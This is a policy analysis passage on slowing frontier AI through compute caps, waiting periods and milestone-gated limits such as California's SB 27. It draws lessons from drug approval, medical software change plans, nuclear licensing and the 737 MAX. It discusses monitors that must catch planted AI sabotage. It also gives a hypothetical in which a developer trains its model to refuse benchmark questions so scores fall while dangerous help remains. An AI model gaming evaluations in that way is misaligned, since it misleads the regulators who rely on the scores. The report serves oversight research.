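### What the bill's supporters want changed

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, strongly support SB 27. They have also advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. They like the bill's combination of a compute cap and a waiting period because the cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more once AI systems did most of the research. They think the bill might, "quite optimistically", provide about a year for safety research and for national or international agreements.

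Their main criticism is that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt. A company could do its research with smaller models and avoid the waiting period, and perhaps the cap as well. They believe efficiency is already improving fast enough that a new model below that threshold would outperform the larger, older models available during a wait of several months.

That depends on how quickly efficiency improves. If it improves sixfold a year, it improves by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, in six months. A new model just below the line would then match one trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP half a year earlier, but not one trained with 9 × 10^25. If progress were twice as fast, the six-month gain would be sixfold, and the new model would come much closer to matching the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model. A company could also train a small model for research tasks, without the broad knowledge that customers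 expect. So the exemption may do limited damage at first, but the damage would grow quickly. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

They also fear that the bill would do too little and take effect too late. One group member's median forecast for AI that outperforms human AI researchers is May 2027, a month after the limits are due to start. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and compute use, but for the first 18 months, until October 2028, the bill would neither require independent verification nor let the state audit the figures itself.

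The bill would also let developers choose how to count operations, so a company with several types of chip could pick the counting method and assign its chips to make its research share look as small as possible. A startup could use a leading company's newest model for research without any waiting period, and the results might get back to that company. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, by seeking a court order or fines of up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is higher, for each violation and each day.

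### Amodei's essays and rolling thresholds

Amodei called for pacing before Pachocki did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in the autumn of 2026, he suggested that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. His second essay, from November, outlined federal-style legislation based on five principles. Developers would assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep companies from reaching recursive self-improvement in its full form, and a further principle would set a pace for the whole frontier.

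His speed limits have the same aim as SB 27, and according to Lifland and colleagues he calls a delay like the bill's a "waiting period". He rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable. SB 11, another California bill introduced on the same day as SB 27, would impose an outright moratorium.

An earlier plan, *rolling thresholds*, is closer to ordinary staged regulation. It would put all the frontier companies on one schedule of training, evaluation and approval, so they would reach each new level together. This would remove the advantage of being approved first. But if one company's model failed its evaluation, officials would have to decide whether to delay everyone or let the others continue, and someone would have reason to object either way. Pachocki's limits avoid that question by making the next step depend on progress in monitoring, which companies could achieve at different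 times.

A common schedule would also leave companies free to improve their methods while they waited. Lorica raises the same problem with a limit on pretraining. If efficiency improved sixfold during a one-year hold, a company could then do a training run six times as effective as its last one without buying more chips. Officials could prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit in small steps. SB 27 deals with the cause more directly by counting experiments to find better methods towards its cap.

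### Who sets the milestone and who checks it

Nobody has yet specified a milestone precisely enough to use. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" names a type of tool but not how well it must work. A usable version might require the monitor to catch all of 300 acts of sabotage that outside testers plant using the strongest available model, with the model's written reasoning hidden. Even a perfect score would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the monitor misses no more than about 1 per cent of such acts. The limit is also hard to set. Pachocki says he does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

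Zach Stein-Perlman, one of Lifland's co-authors, makes a stronger objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He says researchers have no way to get strong evidence that resuming development is safe, and are unlikely to find one soon. If so, a limit tied to such evidence would either stay in place for a very long time or give way to commercial pressure.

The best reply is that a milestone only has to justify the next step, which can be small, rather than prove that all future models are safe. But at the recent rate of progress, 0.156 in log-perplexity a year, a step of 0.02 takes about six and a half weeks, and evaluators could hardly run a serious new test that often. A step of 0.08 would give them about six months but carry more risk. The size of the step therefore matters as much as the choice of test, and nobody has proposed a figure for either.

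Another objection, from the critic Karpf, is that the companies would be pacing themselves. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that each company would measure its score on its own private code. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that doing so had hurt its competitive position. Their essay named no outside verifier. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders may not learn about either decision until months later.

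Companies do have some reason to support limits that bind all of them. The embedded evaluators in Kaplan's reply could check the scores, but they could not order a company to stop. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, said competition keeps companies from adopting even basic safety practices that already exist. If he is right, a voluntary limit would be weakest when a company thought a competitor was about to break it. A legal limit would hold better, but only if the state could check the companies' figures, so the delay in SB 27's verification is a serious flaw.

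Foreign competitors might also ignore the limits. Stein-Perlman warns that companies under a cap on model capability would keep discovering better training methods, and that if China stole them, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. Amodei proposes combining talks with export controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips. He welcomed an agreement between the two governments to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, although a hotline does not limit what either side builds.

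A lead over foreign companies gives American companies some room to slow down. Suppose they are eight months ahead. If they stop and their competitors continue at the old pace, the lead is gone in eight months. If they slow to 52 per cent of the old pace, the upper end of the slowdown that Ivanov's central estimate implies, the lead lasts 8 / 0.48, or about 17 months. It would last longer if the competitors depended on copying American methods. A pacing rule would need strong security from the start, because the theft of a model's weights could erase the lead in a day.

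## Evidence from medicines and medical software

No AI company has yet worked under a binding capability limit, so nobody can measure the effects of one. Drug companies have had to pass regulatory gates for decades, and researchers have counted the outcomes. Medical software regulators have also had to deal with products that, like AI models, change after approval.

### How drug trials widen exposure

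Before an American company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal test results and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. The company then tests the drug on larger groups to answer a harder question each time.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | Whether the drug works |
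| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Does the drug seem to act on the disease, and at what dose? | Small benefits and uncommon side effects |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to a few thousand patients | Do patients do better than on a placebo or the existing treatment? | Rare harms and harms that take years to appear |
| After approval | Anyone whose doctor prescribes it | What goes wrong in ordinary use? | Harms that nobody connects with the drug |

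A Phase 3 trial usually has a *control arm*, a group of patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers randomly assign patients to this group or to the one that gets the drug, so patients who would have recovered anyway should be about equally common in both. A clear difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that the drug caused it.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes between 2006 and 2015. Multiplying the success rates for the three phases and the final application gave a drug entering phase 1 a 9.6 per cent chance of approval. Only 30.7 per cent of candidates in phase 2 went on to phase 3, which is close to the combined success rate of the other three steps (0.096 / 0.307, or about 31 per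 cent). Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warn that estimates from industry databases may be affected by selection bias. Companies also abandon some drugs because they run out of money or cannot recruit enough patients.

Many drugs that don't work still pass phase 2. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 phase 3 trials of new treatments, of which 54 per cent failed, 57 per cent of those for inadequate efficacy. So in about 31 per cent of the trials (0.54 × 0.57), a treatment that had looked promising enough to justify a large trial did not work well enough.

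Good evidence takes a long time to collect. According to *From Signal to Certainty*, phase 3 trials enrol about 630 patients on average and last 38 months, compared with 27.8 months for phase 1. The median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind used to support an approval, is about $19 million. A frontier developer could afford that but could not wait 38 months. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons would grow about 1,500-fold in that period (2^(38/3.6)).

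Trials of this size also miss rare harms. If 315 of 630 patients take a drug that seriously harms one person in 1,000, there is a 73 per cent chance (0.999^315) that none of the 315 will suffer that harm. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions added warnings to the label, but two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, and on 24 of the other 39. This suggests that regulators find more problems when they require safety data, although the FDA may have required it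 for drugs it was already worried about.

### Approval now, proof later

In 1992, in response to the HIV epidemic, the FDA created *accelerated approval* so that it could decide on some drugs earlier. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition on the basis of a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real. If it is, the FDA grants regular approval. Otherwise, the agency can withdraw the drug. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half of them became regular approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

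A regulator could let an AI developer release a model on early test results, on condition that stronger evidence followed. Regulators have approved some cancer drugs on the same terms, and the stronger evidence has often not followed.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) used public FDA data to identify 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. To allow time for the confirmatory trials, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff assessed clinical benefit only for the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up. They counted a benefit if a trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

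Trials showed such a benefit for 20 of the 46 (43 per cent). They failed to show one for 19 and had not yet produced results for the other seven. The FDA had converted 29 (63 per cent) to regular approval, so at least nine conversions lacked evidence that patients lived longer or better. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and the remaining seven were still waiting for a decision after a median of 6.3 years.

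This is because the FDA often accepted a second surrogate in place of proof. Of the 48 conversions in the ten-year sample, 19 rested on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the cancer gets worse. Seven rested on how many patients' tumours responded, and one went ahead despite a negative trial. Some of these drugs may still help patients. In slower cancers, patients often go on to other treatments, which can hide a drug's effect on survival. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that Cliff recommends collecting good data on patients' quality of life in such cases. He also warned that once the FDA converts an approval, it has much less leverage to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

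Approval counts reveal little about how many people gained or lost. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) combines trial results with insurance data to estimate the effect of early access on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. About 179,000 patients got early access to 90 cancer treatments that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. They gained an estimated 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months each on average.

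Three of the 90 treatments produced 68 per cent of that gain. Another 41 produced none, and four appeared to shorten lives. The model set the gain to zero where trials had not measured survival, so it may have missed some benefits. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That is well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts commonly treat as good value.

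Early approval saved lives, and a regulator that had waited for proof would have given up most of the gain from a few very good drugs. The harm from the poor ones depended heavily on how long they stayed on sale. Among the breast cancer treatments, those without a survival benefit took an average of 36.4 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 16.3 months for those with one. A company with a good drug has a strong reason to finish its trial, but a company with a poor one benefits from delay because it can keep selling the drug until the result comes in. An AI developer with provisional permission to release a model would have the same incentive to delay.

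An easier approval route can also attract products that have failed a harder one. Some experts interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues described accelerated approval as a "salvage option" for such drugs. In 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that cost $56,000 a year, and three of the agency's outside advisers resigned over the decision. A congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the FDA had used this route to get around insufficient evidence for full approval.

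### What the 2022 reform changed

In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials had missed the original completion date for those trials. Congress changed the law at the end of that year to let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and other milestones, and use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. Companies must now report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

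Starting the confirmatory trial early matters because recruitment gets harder after approval, when patients can get the drug from their doctor and have less reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo. In its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA expects the trial to have a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date believable, and at least some patients enrolled. Where recruitment after approval would be especially difficult, the FDA may require enrolment to be complete before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a trial that cannot start until there is an outbreak.

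*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* supports the reform because it found that confirmatory trials finished sooner if they began before accelerated approval. This may be partly because companies start trials early for the drugs they expect to succeed. It is too soon to tell whether the reform has made confirmatory evidence more reliable. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* lists 12 new accelerated approvals in 2025 as of 4 December, and at the usual pace many of those drugs will not have a final result until 2028 or later.

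An AI regulator could copy the reform fairly directly. If it let Calder release Larkspur before Calder had finished testing whether its monitors catch sabotage, it could require Calder to hire the testers and complete a first round of tests before release, then report every month. It could go further than the FDA and make the permission expire on a fixed date unless the final results had arrived, so Calder would lose money by delaying.

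### Europe's adaptive pathways pilot

In March 2014, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a pilot of a more gradual approach called *adaptive pathways*. A company would first get a medicine approved for a small group of patients likely to benefit most. It would then collect evidence under a binding plan, and the EMA would widen or narrow the group as results came in. The pilot used only existing types of authorisation.

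EMA's *Adaptive pathways* reports that companies submitted 62 applications to the pilot and the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six went on to formal advice from the EMA together with the bodies that assess whether a medicine is worth its price, and one received scientific advice from the EMA alone. The agency advised most applicants to use the traditional route. It concluded that the pilot showed that regulators, assessors, doctors and patients could agree on a plan for gathering evidence, but this is a much weaker finding than showing that the approach helps patients.

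Critics objected most strongly to the plan to rely on data from ordinary medical use. Germany's institute for assessing medicines, IQWiG, said that neither companies nor the EMA had worked out how to draw reliable conclusions about benefit and harm from such data, as Medical Xpress (2016) reported. Without a control arm, it is hard to tell whether patients improved because of the drug. In a joint critique published by Prescrire (2016), independent drug bulletins and consumer groups called the pilot "clearly a failure" and complained that commercial secrecy had kept important details from the public.

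*Biomodifying the 'natural'* recounts that some critics also thought the EMA was exceeding its mandate, because the European Parliament had earlier refused to widen the use of conditional approvals. Others objected that the EMA had left out the organisations that pay for medicines, which would have to set a price while the evidence was still changing. The EMA ended the pilot in 2016 but kept exploring the idea within its joint advice procedure, where it said it would include patients and payers.

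### Agreeing on changes in advance

Software that looks for disease in a scan can improve when its maker retrains it on new data. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker instead tells the FDA in advance which changes it intends to make. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes; a protocol for making and testing each one, including the results it must achieve; and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

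*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test set. The developers also had to show that the new version did no worse than the old one in particular groups of patients, so that a better average could not hide a decline in some groups.

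The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and again in August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give a device's maker blanket permission to replace the model, sell the device for a new purpose, or let it keep learning by itself.

Frequent updating is still unusual. The number of AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, and had passed 1,500 by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*. But makers generally lock a device's software once it is authorised. A successful update to one device doesn't show how often a plan would let a harmful update through. To measure that, the FDA would have to compare many updated devices with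 their earlier versions in ordinary use.

The agency's current reporting system is poorly suited to that comparison. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in performance does not count as a reportable event, so it does not appear in the FDA's database of adverse events. If a device's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 per cent, it will miss 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100, but none of the missed diagnoses will necessarily look like a malfunction.

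The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but not if the provider defined the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. If regulators accepted a phrase such as "improvements to accuracy", the exception could cover almost any retraining.

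A change plan could also let Calder release updates to Larkspur without going back to the release gate after every large round of retraining. Calder could list further reinforcement learning on coding tasks as a planned change. After each round, it would repeat the cyber and biology tests and hire a new team to attack the filter. It could release the update if no score crossed a milestone and the team failed to defeat the filter. Otherwise, it would have to return to the gate. A medical plan mainly guards against a device getting worse, but Calder's plan would also have to detect whether Larkspur had become better at dangerous tasks, including ones the retraining was not meant to affect.

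### The first device of a new kind

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the economist Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new kind spent 34 per cent longer in FDA review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. She estimated that the delay added at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing the first device to market.

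Stern found that the longer reviews had little to do with reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives her example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions went into a new product category, and their makers faced the longer review even though the agency had years of experience with the technology. The FDA had not published how it would judge these devices.

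Stern's working paper reports that approval times fell by 2.8 months for heart valves and 6.6 months for drug-coated stents after the FDA published such guidance. *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, from Smith School of Business, puts the average fall across nine types of device at about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. Some of this may come from experience, since an agency tends to write guidance once it has reviewed a few examples, but the defibrillator case suggests that experience alone isn't enough to shorten approval times.

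The delay also seems to discourage small companies from going first. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that private companies with revenue under $500 million made 14 per cent of the later devices but only 7 per cent of the first ones.

The first AI model to cross a capability threshold would be like the first medical device of its kind. A regulator could reasonably examine it for longer, because nobody has seen that ability in use. But part of the delay in Stern's data came from missing criteria, and an AI regulator could avoid that part by publishing the required tests when models reach the warning level. Otherwise the developer would have to negotiate the test while the release of its finished model was on hold, and its competitors would later benefit from the result.

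### What carries over to frontier AI

A control group also works well for testing what a model helps people do. In Larkspur's biology trial, the control group was the half of the volunteers who used an ordinary search engine. Such a trial has to take place before release, because once Larkspur is public, volunteers in the control group can use it at home. The FDA wants confirmatory trials to start early for the same reason. Volunteers in the control group can also use other companies' models, and a trial that allowed this would measure only what Larkspur adds beyond what those models provide.

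A randomized trial cannot show whether releasing a model makes a major cyberattack more likely, because a regulator cannot give the model to a random half of the world and compare the two halves. It could compare the years before and after a release, but security software, rival models and attackers would also have changed.

Drug trials also have a defined group of patients, and the FDA approves the drug for that group. Nobody in the trial is trying to make the drug do harm. A general-purpose model's users have all sorts of aims, and a few will look for its most dangerous uses, so a month without incidents among 1,000 friendly testers is weak evidence of what criminals could do with it. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the people who take it, so a trial with 50 volunteers puts about 50 people at risk. One person using Larkspur to attack a hospital could harm thousands who had never used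 it. Starting with a small group still helps find accidents, but for misuse, who is in the group matters more than how large it is.

Change control plans partly address Carpenter and Ezell's objection that a drug stays the same while a model changes, at least for updates that a developer can describe in advance. The speed of AI releases is a bigger obstacle. Successful accelerated approvals take about three years to become regular ones, whereas Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months. If proof about Fable 5 took three years, hardly anyone would still be using the model by then. Provisional permission for AI would therefore need confirmatory tests that take weeks, or evidence that applies to a whole series of models.

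Benchmark scores are surrogates too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that a surrogate must correlate with the outcome, and that a change in the surrogate after treatment must also predict a change in how patients fare. Across many models, scores on questions about pathogens may rise along with the help a model can give a novice. But if Calder trained Larkspur to refuse multiple-choice questions about pathogens, Larkspur's score would fall, while a novice who asked differently might get just as much help. Before accepting a lower score as evidence that a safeguard works, a regulator would need trials with human volunteers before and after such training showing that the help had fallen too.

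## Evidence from nuclear reactors and aircraft

Engineers keep changing a reactor or an aircraft while they build it, whereas a drug company cannot redesign a molecule halfway through a trial. Nuclear and aviation regulators have had to decide how much of a design a company must fix before work starts, who may approve later changes, and how much to re-examine after each change.

### Two routes to a reactor licence

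An American company that wants to build a nuclear power plant has long been able to choose between Part 50 and Part 52 of the federal regulations. Part 50, which dates from 1956, requires two approvals. The company first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit, usually with a preliminary design. It completes the design as it builds, then submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that the law requires a public hearing before the construction permit, and that opponents can request another before the operating licence.

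Under this system, a company could spend billions before it knew whether it would be allowed to run the plant. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant in the mid-1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. Local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, the licensing dispute went on for years, and the plant never entered commercial operation.

The NRC later explained that it created Part 52 in 1989 to settle safety and environmental questions earlier and encourage standard designs. Part 52 treats the site and the design as separate modules. An early site permit approves a location for 10 to 20 years without specifying the reactor, and a design certification approves a reactor for 15 years without specifying the location. A company can cite both when it applies for a combined licence to build and operate a plant, and the NRC does not reopen the questions they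 settled.

Before the company can load fuel, the NRC must still find that the plant has met every acceptance criterion in its licence. The licence sets these criteria for a list of inspections, tests and analyses, which the company carries out. According to the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors*, an opponent who wants a hearing at this stage must give initial evidence that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and that this matters for safety.

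Part 52 therefore moves most of the regulatory debate to the start of the licensing process. In return, the company must commit to a nearly complete design before building anything.

### Building to a certified design at Vogtle

Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, were the first reactors to go through the whole Part 52 process. The NRC issued the combined licences in February 2012, and workers began laying steel reinforcing bars for the base of unit 3. In March the NRC ruled that the contractor's layout did not match the certified design. The work stopped until early August, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle making good progress despite delay*.

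By August 2023, the NRC had finished processing 195 requests to amend the Vogtle licences, or about one every three weeks. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), an NRC review of the project, gives examples with little bearing on safety. The licence specified nitrogen for a test of the emergency cooling tanks. The plant's nitrogen system wasn't ready and compressed air would have worked, but the company still needed an amendment to use air. Some edits to a bibliography also needed an amendment. The licence also required an inspection of certain cables in their final position before fuel loading, although workers could install them only afterwards.

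The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 days in 2016. NRC managers then set a target of 180 days for most requests and created a faster process for simple ones. Two requests went through the faster process, in 46 and 63 days. The NRC could also let the company make a change at its own risk during the review, provided the company reversed the change if the NRC refused the amendment. In January 2023, the company needed an amendment to brace a vibrating pipe. Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3* reports that the NRC approved the amendment the day after receiving the request.

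The final gate worked much better. Amendments had merged or deleted criteria, cutting unit 3's list from 875 to 398. The company reported on 29 July 2022 that it had met them all, and the NRC cleared the reactor to load fuel five days later. For unit 4, the NRC took eight days. Part 52 had prevented a repeat of Shoreham, where a finished plant stood idle during a licensing dispute.

The company carried out the required tests itself, but the NRC checked a large sample. Roberts, in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, counts 143,000 inspection hours for the two units by mid-2022, the equivalent of roughly eight people working full-time for ten years. Inspectors spent about 47 per cent fewer hours directly checking the acceptance criteria at unit 4 than at unit 3, partly because they had learned from the first unit and partly because builders had less work to redo. This is some evidence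 for the benefits of standard designs.

### Separating licensing from the other causes

When Georgia approved the project in 2009, the owners expected to spend $14 billion and open the reactors in 2016 and 2017. Unit 3 entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023, 87 months after an early target of April 2016. Fortune (2023) put the owners' projected capital and financing costs at $31 billion.

Georgia Power, the main owner, blamed late approval of the design documents for the first seven months of delay. If the five-month stoppage over the reinforcing bars did not overlap with those months, the two come to 12 of the 87 months, or about 14 per cent. This total excludes any time the company lost to smaller amendments.

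The regulator and the industry disagree about the effects of requiring approval for changes. Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay, since it almost always decided by the date the company had requested. NEI, the industry's trade association, says in its *White Paper* that waiting for approval forced builders to reorder work and move resources, which raised costs. Both can be right, because the NRC's punctuality doesn't show that the changes needed approval in the first place.

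Westinghouse helped build four AP1000s in China, outside the NRC's authority, and they also ran well behind schedule, though they took less time than the American ones. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Vogtle Unit 3 Has Started Commercial Operations. What's Next for the AP1000?* cites a US Department of Energy report that attributes Vogtle's overruns to an incomplete design, poor scheduling and quality control, a shortage of experienced workers, and the pandemic. At a sister project in South Carolina, parts of the design were still unfinished in September 2015, more than three years after the NRC issued the licence. New NRC requirements in 2009 had contributed to the design problem by forcing changes to the building that shields the reactor. Westinghouse declared bankruptcy in 2017, and the South Carolina owners abandoned their reactors after spending $9 billion.

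Southern Nuclear took over management of Vogtle after the bankruptcy. Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023) attributes about $4 billion of later cost growth to imprudent management, including schedules the company could never have met. The group worked for state officials who were contesting how much customers should pay, so it had a reason to emphasise the company's mistakes. But the group had warned since 2018 that the official completion dates were unrealistic, and unit 3 opened 20 months late.

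On this evidence, licensing was a secondary cause. Part 52 is meant for companies that have a nearly finished design, but Vogtle's owners did not have one detailed enough to build from. The licence made many details legally binding before engineers had worked out how to build them, so ordinary corrections required licence amendments.

### Britain's assessment in steps

Britain examines a reactor design before anyone commits to building it, but leaves more of the design open. In the Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation reviews safety and security, while environmental regulators review waste and discharges. In the first of the current version's three steps, the regulators and the vendor agree on the scope and timetable. In the second, the regulators look for fundamental flaws in the vendor's safety case, and in the third they examine the detailed evidence. A vendor can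 stop after the second step, having learned about any serious problems at a fraction of the full cost.

Even after a design passes all three steps, the operator needs a site licence before building it. The regulator can also halt work at agreed points, such as the first pour of nuclear concrete, until it accepts the evidence for the next stage.

Under an earlier four-step version, regulators could also give interim approval with a list of unresolved issues. The AP1000 received interim approval in December 2011 with 51 issues outstanding. Westinghouse had no British customer, so it paused the work, resumed it in 2014 and received full approval in 2017. By then, builders in Georgia had been working on the same design for years. Many of the 51 issues concerned evidence that British regulators wanted to see, so the list does not show that the American design was unsafe. Westinghouse could put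 off resolving the issues without leaving a half-built plant idle.

The process is slow, taking about five years for a full assessment. In Britain, companies have started building only one of the first four designs to complete it. Adapting a foreign design can still be expensive. The head of the Hinkley Point C project, which uses the one design under construction, said in 2024 that meeting British requirements had taken 7,000 changes.

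### Part 53

The United States now has a third, optional route, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC (2026) says it suits any type of reactor and lets developers complete licensing in stages. Part 50 was written around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions from rules that did not fit them.

Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 drops Part 50's list of general design criteria and instead has the applicant analyse how its own reactor could fail. Some limits remain numerical. In accidents that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle, a person at the site boundary may not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period. For other events, the applicant proposes a measure of overall risk, subject to the NRC's approval, and may not rely on a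 single piece of equipment or human action for protection. Companies can also load fuel at a factory and transport the reactor to its site.

Part 53 should make it easier to change details that do not affect safety. Such changes caused much of the paperwork at Vogtle. But NRC staff will have to judge more arguments case by case, and nobody has yet built a plant under the rule, so it is not yet known whether the process is faster.

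The NRC is still revising the older routes. In July, it proposed focusing its oversight of construction on the systems that matter most for safety (NRC, 2026). In October, it finalised a narrower rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and War. The NRC will still independently evaluate the safety of each commercial project, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026).

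### Approving an aircraft and its changes

The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, its production and each finished aircraft separately. A *type certificate* covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to reproduce it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. To get a type certificate, the maker agrees with the FAA on the certification basis, then supplies calculations, laboratory results and flight tests. *Certified Safe* adapted the type certificate for AI.

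A maker that alters an approved aircraft can apply to amend the existing certificate. Under the *changed-product rule*, the altered aircraft must meet the latest requirements, with broad exceptions. Older requirements can still apply if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the area they cover, or if meeting the newer ones would be impractical or add little to safety. For example, a maker that lengthens the fuselage has to re-examine the structure and the evacuation plan, but not the unchanged radios. This avoids a lot of repeated work, and years of service can be better evidence about a part than a new test.

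The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. It approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing also obtained an exception from newer requirements for cockpit warnings, after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

### How the checks on the 737 MAX missed a danger

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. At first, MCAS worked only at high speed, moved the tail's horizontal surface by about 0.6 degrees, and needed two kinds of sensor reading. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees, and made it depend on a single sensor that measures the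 angle of the oncoming air.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. The pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Several separate approvals had depended on assumptions that failed together:

| Part of the approval | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS software | Pilots would quickly recognise and counter a mistaken activation | MCAS activated repeatedly while other alarms distracted the pilots |
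| Sensor | One was enough, because a mistaken activation would not be catastrophic | One false reading led to each crash |
| Pilot training | MCAS would hardly ever operate in normal flight, so the manual could leave it out | The extended version could activate soon after take-off |

The first assumption determined how reliable MCAS had to be. FAA guidance allows a failure with "major" effects up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion. Boeing classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as major. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might not recover, the standard would have been 10,000 times stricter, and a single sensor could not have met that standard.

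The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not all the alarms a faulty sensor would set off. The House Transportation Committee's final report in September 2020 described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

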